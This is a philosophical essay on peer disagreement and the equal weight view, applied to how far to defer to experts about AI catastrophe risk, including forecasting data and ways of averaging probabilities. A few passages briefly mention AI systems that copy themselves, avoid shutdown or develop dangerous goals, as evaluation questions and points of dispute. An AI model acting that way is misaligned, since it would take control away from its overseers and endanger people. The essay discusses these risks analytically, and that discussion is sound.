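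He also argues that the equal weight view can make rational belief too easy to get. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in a hypothesis, but yours is 0.7 and your peer's is 0.9. You split the difference and settle on 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both of you, although neither of you had a good reason to think the hypothesis likely, and you have each learned only that the other made a similar mistake.

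The total evidence view also gives Kelly an answer to the bootstrapping argument. Elga assumed that any rival view must require you to favour yourself by some fixed amount, such as 70%, whenever you and a peer disagree. Kelly's view has no fixed amount, because the evidence will favour you in some disputes and your peer in others. If you can see that it keeps favouring you, you may gradually conclude that you are the better judge. Kelly finds nothing absurd in this. You might take a fellow student for a peer after the first meeting of a seminar, then change your mind after a term of hearing him defend his views badly.

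Kelly adds that Elga's ban on bootstrapping fits poorly with his answer to the spinelessness objection. Suppose you first learn everything you and a friend disagree about, including abortion, souls and rights. Elga allows you to conclude that she is not your peer, and you keep your views even after you find that you agree about many other moral questions. Now suppose you learn of the agreements first and reasonably count her as a peer. When the disagreements emerge, you may not use them to demote her, so you have to suspend judgment. You know the same facts about her in both cases, and it seems wrong that the order in which you learned them should decide what you may believe. A defender of Elga could say that you should reassess her using everything you know, but would then have to explain which of her opinions may count towards the assessment.

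The main difficulty for Kelly's view is knowing whether you are the one who has read the evidence correctly. He admits that good and bad reasoning can feel the same to the person reasoning. He replies that someone who recognises what the evidence supports is usually better justified in thinking so than someone who has made a mistake, even if she can't prove this to her opponent. That may be true, but each party to a political dispute will think she is the one who recognises what the evidence supports. On Kelly's view, then, the person who is right may keep some of her confidence, but the view doesn't help anyone find out who that person is.

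It also protects confidence less as the number of peers grows. If very many people judged a question independently and divided evenly, Kelly thinks they should all suspend judgment, whatever the original evidence supported. He denies that most real controversies are like this, because people often take their opinions from one another. He cites G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation mostly accepted the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and other truths, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. In a dispute like that, the arguments should count for more.

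### Whether conciliation costs less than it seems

Weintraub defends the equal weight view but thinks it requires less suspension of judgment than people suppose. Some philosophers who reject the view are peers of its defenders, so its defenders should become less sure of it and therefore give some weight to steadfast views when they respond to other disagreements.

Using a method that she takes from Matt Weiner, she works out where this process should stop. Suppose you begin certain of the equal weight view, and a peer is equally certain that nobody should ever move in response to disagreement. Let c be your new credence in the equal weight view. If that view is correct, you should have moved halfway, to ½. If your peer is correct, you should have stayed at 1. Weighting each answer by how likely you now think it is gives:

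c = c × ½ + (1 − c) × 1

The solution is c = 2/3. Some critics say you should then keep compromising with your peer until you have almost no confidence left in the view. Weintraub answers that you have learned nothing new since the first compromise, so you have no reason to make another.

Suppose you are certain that abortion is permissible and a peer is certain that it is not. The equal weight view alone would lower your confidence to 1/2. If you are only two-thirds confident in that view, the same calculation lowers your confidence that abortion is permissible to 2/3, which Weintraub thinks may be enough for belief.

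The benefit is smaller in more realistic cases. In the earlier example of 100 assessors split over five positions, the equal weight view alone lowered your credence from 90% to 20%. If you give that view a weight of two-thirds and complete steadfastness a weight of one-third, your credence falls to about 43%. Weintraub also concedes that perhaps nobody holds the extreme view she uses as the rival. If the rival view instead lowered your credence from 100% to 75% when a peer is certain you are wrong, your credences in the equal weight view and about abortion would both come out at 60%.

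In *Conciliating to avoid moral scepticism*, Nick Küspert defends his claim that agreement supports moral beliefs just as disagreement weakens them. He argues that your trust in someone's testimony should depend on how reliable you already thought she was, not on whether she agrees with you. For example, if you and a peer are each 70% reliable on a yes-or-no question and judge it independently, you should be 50% confident in your answer if she disagrees and about 84% confident if she agrees.

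Küspert argues that even when another person believes the same thing as you for the same reason, their agreement can add something, because they can confirm that you have understood the reason correctly, just as a dissenter can make you doubt it. Agreement may seem unimportant simply because we expect it. If you had expected a friend to disagree with you about euthanasia, you would learn more from finding that she agreed.

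Küspert accepts that conciliation will leave us uncertain about some disputed moral questions, but he thinks we should suspend judgment on them only temporarily, since wider agreement could restore our confidence. He contrasts this with moral scepticism, the view that we should suspend judgment permanently. The difference matters most on questions where opinion is already shifting. But people have argued about abortion for generations, and someone who waits for agreement on it may never have a conviction to act on.

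## How far to defer to others about AI risk

People who wonder whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe face the same problem, often without a settled conviction. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a LessWrong post, a doctoral student who researches these risks admits to not knowing how large they are. The student puts the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years between 5% and 95%, and the chance that such AI would then do permanent, catastrophic harm between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying the low figures gives a risk of 0.005%, and multiplying the high ones gives about 90%.

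The student is so unsure partly because many people who are at least as clever, and who have thought about AI for much longer, disagree with whatever the student currently thinks. The student's view also keeps changing with whatever they have just read. Deferring to experts would help if it were clear who they are. AI safety researchers have studied the arguments most, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. AI researchers in general are less likely to have chosen their field for that reason, but those who dismiss the risk often seem not to have considered the arguments they attack.

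The student finds it more useful to look for points that experts concede to the other side. Many AI risk sceptics seem to accept much of what the worried side claims, which is partly why the student's upper figures are so high. Concessions are good evidence because you can notice them without first deciding who is right about the risk.

Elga's view would not by itself produce such wide ranges, because once you have decided how reliable each person is, you should usually be able to reach a fairly definite credence. The student has trouble with the earlier step of deciding whom to trust.

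### Strong epistemic modesty

Epistemic modesty means letting other people's opinions determine much of your own. Its strongest version applies the equal weight view to peers and gives your own impression almost no weight compared with the opinions of people who know the subject far better. Suppose you put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30% and a peer puts it at 10%. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of you and would settle on a figure in between. Defenders of strong modesty think you should do the same, since you have no better reason than the outsider to think you are more reliable than your peer.

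They also point out that averages are often more accurate than individuals. If the typical error of one person's estimate is σ, and 100 people make independent errors, the typical error of their average is only σ/10. But people who read the same books and talk to the same friends tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average of n estimates is:

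σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 people's estimates reduces the error only to about 0.71σ, and adding thousands more would hardly reduce it further. So a large group of experts on AI risk may provide much less evidence than its size suggests.

Strong modesty also rules out the step that Elga's reply needs, in which Ann rates Beth below herself because they disagree about souls, rights and other linked questions. A man who thinks he has squared the circle could use the same method to conclude that every mathematician is incompetent. Defenders of strong modesty say that when people you would otherwise trust reject your argument, you should lose confidence in the argument rather than in them. This is good advice for an amateur who disagrees with mathematicians, because mathematics has a long record of settling questions correctly. The study of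 AI catastrophe has no such record, so it is harder to tell who is in the amateur's position.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to develop and popularise concern about AI risk, rejects modesty altogether. *Ingroup Deference*, an essay on when members of a community should trust one another's opinions, summarises his case. He argues that modesty would require you to take seriously the possibility that God exists, and the possibility that you are as deluded as a patient in a psychiatric ward. He thinks this shows that something is wrong with modesty, and that you should instead keep track of how reliable different people are, including yourself. *Ingroup Deference* is willing to take both possibilities seriously. It also objects that your opponents may think they have tracked reliability too, and may have reached the opposite conclusion.

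Yudkowsky is right that you may use specific knowledge about yourself. Someone who has checked hundreds of her forecasts against the results has much more to go on than a feeling that she is reliable. Elga's formula lets her take that record into account, but nobody has a long record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

Modesty is compatible with investigating a hunch. Like Holly in Barnett's drug example, a researcher who suspects that the experts have overlooked a danger can look into it while relying on their estimate for her other decisions. Investigating may be worth her time even if she is probably wrong, because the discovery would matter a great deal if she were right.

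She should also tell people which of her two opinions she is reporting. Suppose three researchers independently estimate the risk at 30%, 3% and 3%, which average 12%. If the second first averages her figure with the first researcher's, she announces 16.5%. If the third then averages the two announced figures with her own 3%, she gets 16.5% instead of 12%, because she has counted the first researcher's opinion one and a half times.

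### Deferring to a pioneer

Yudkowsky has thought about AI risk for longer than almost anyone, and by 2022 he was saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argues that people should not defer to him more than to other intelligent people who have spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel's evidence is a series of confident predictions:

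- In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably lead to human extinction.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to produce an AI that would quickly transform the world. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

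Garfinkel describes these examples as cherry-picked and says that a complete survey would look better for Yudkowsky. Garfinkel later conceded that the post did too little to weigh this record against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights, so it didn't properly support its main claim.

One critic replied that when people break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People with cleaner records on AI risk have often made no bold claims. Judging people by their mistakes could also favour those who only repeat what their colleagues think, and others would then defer to people who were themselves deferring. The critic argued that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that few people have been better than Yudkowsky at finding important ideas about AI.

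Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative but thinks that how much weight to give his probabilities is a separate question. Someone deciding what to do needs to know whether the risk is closer to 5% or to 99%. I think this distinction is correct, and Elga's definition of a peer supports it, since the definition concerns only how likely someone is to be right. Garfinkel also notes that being early can count against a person's probabilities, because one way to reach a conclusion before everyone else is to be too confident in weak evidence.

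### When a community agrees

Many people who worry about AI belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. *Ingroup Deference* asks whether effective altruists should give extra weight to one another's opinions. People often argue that they should, because outsiders haven't studied the arguments. The essay's example is a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky has studied the question far more, but Zuckerberg's refusal to be swayed by his warnings is some evidence against them. Likewise, Sikh scholars know the arguments for Sikhism best, but that doesn't oblige everyone else to accept it.

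The essay proposes looking at how a group came to hold its unusual opinion. The members' agreement deserves more weight if they began with ordinary views and changed them after doing research than if they held the opinion from the start or joined because they already held it.

A worked example shows how much this can matter. Half of a population starts with a credence of 33% in some claim and half with 50%. A researcher from this population investigates the claim. There is a 10% chance that her findings will justify raising a person's credence by 17 percentage points, a 10% chance that they will justify lowering it by as much, and an 80% chance that she will learn nothing useful. She ends at 50%. A stranger can't tell whether she started at 33% and found good evidence or started at 50% and found none. The second is eight times as likely, so the stranger should raise his credence by only about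 2 points. A friend who knows that she started at 33% should raise his by the full 17.

Applying this to AI, *Ingroup Deference* recommends giving the movement's opinions slightly more weight than other people's on existential risk, and significantly more on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth. Many members worried about existential risk before they had done much research, and people who found the worry absurd tended to leave. The author thinks more members began with ordinary expectations about growth and changed their minds.

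This test respects independence better than Elga's does, because you can ask why people changed their minds without first deciding whether they were right. It is still hard to apply fairly, because members know their friends' histories best but also have the strongest motive to remember their friends as having responded to evidence.

### Whether argument narrows the gap

A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that the experts should work through their disagreement together before anyone tried to put a number on the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) reports an attempt to do this in April and May 2023. The project brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.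 Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and the other two were specialists.

For eight weeks the sceptics and the worried participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments were not what had changed their minds.

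Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, so the participants were already prepared to defer to people they trusted.

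The two groups agreed on much. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of cognitive work. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being.

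The two groups disagreed most about timing and about how to reason. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group gave such arguments more weight and noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct.

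Each group could treat these differences as a reason to rate the other group lower, as Ann does with Beth's views on souls. But the groups shared much more common ground than Ann and Zena, the sociopath in Kornblith's example, and Kornblith would say they shared enough to count each other as peers. If so, the equal weight view required them to move much further than they did.

### Equal weight without an empty mind

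Suppose you count a typical member of each group as equally reliable and round their final figures to 0.1% and 20%. Giving them equal weight still leaves you with an opinion about the risk, but it doesn't determine exactly what that opinion should be.

The simplest method is to average the probabilities, which gives about 10%. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so they are about 0.001 for the sceptic and 0.25 for the worried forecaster. Multiplying the odds and taking the square root gives:

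√(0.001 × 0.25) ≈ 0.016

This converts back to a probability of about 1.6%. Both methods treat the two people the same, but one result is more than six times the other.

The plain average makes sense if you think one of the two has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean makes more sense if you think both have misjudged the same evidence, and that each is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. The geometric mean is also more sensitive to extreme opinions. If the sceptic changed her figure from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average would stay at about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.16%.

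We can't use Elga's formula to choose between them, because it gives only your chance of being right. Being right has a clear meaning when one of you says $43 and the other says $45. But its meaning is less clear when two people give probabilities for an event that will happen at most once, and the best figure may lie between theirs.

Either figure could justify precautions. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive and a precaution would reduce the risk by a tenth. The precaution would save 80 million lives in expectation if the risk were 10%, and about 13 million if it were 1.6%. Even the lower figure would justify a great deal of safety research. A much more drastic step, such as halting AI development for decades, might be worth taking at 10% but not at 1.6%.

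People who disagree about the risk often disagree about the precautions too. A commenter on *Ingroup Deference* warned that averaging each part of a decision separately can then mislead. Suppose the worried forecaster thinks a precaution would remove half of a 20% risk, a gain of 10 percentage points, while the sceptic thinks it would remove a tenth of a 0.1% risk, a gain of 0.01 points. The average gain is about 5 points. If you average the risks and the effects separately, you get 30% of about 10%, or about 3 points. The essay's author replied that ordinary probabilities can handle such cases if you account for how the parts of the decision are connected.

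### What track records can show

Past forecasts offer a way to identify peers without first deciding who is right about catastrophe. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July.

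The experts were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked, AI-generated solution to one. Todd, who had been more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

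These results give us reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress than their record in geopolitics would suggest. They also weaken the sceptics' case where it assumes that change is usually slow. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. A sceptic could answer that although AI has improved quickly, the world has changed slowly, as she expected.

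Accuracy in predicting AI progress may also be weak evidence of who is right about catastrophe. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected very powerful AI by 2100, and questions about progress in many AI capabilities were not among those most likely to change their minds. They disagreed about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A forecaster can predict benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about all three.

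Todd's results are also less independent than they look, because one burst of rapid progress affected most of the forecasts at once. Anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have done well, including company leaders with a commercial reason to predict it.

We can't test forecasts of catastrophe by waiting for one to happen, and years without one will be only weak evidence that the risk is low. If a 20% risk were spread evenly between 2023 and 2100, the chance of reaching 2030 safely would be about 98%. If the total risk were 0.1%, the chance would be 99.99%. If you initially thought the two figures equally likely to be correct, seven safe years should raise your confidence in the lower one only from 50% to about 50.5%. The questions that the two groups chose in advance will be a better test when they resolve in 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much success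 on them should count towards forecasts for 2100.

Suppose the evidence so far persuades you to give the worried group twice as much weight as the sceptics. The weighted average of their probabilities rises from 10% to about 13%, and the weighted geometric mean of the odds rises from 1.6% to about 3.8%. Your estimate still depends more on how you combine the two opinions than on which group you trust more.
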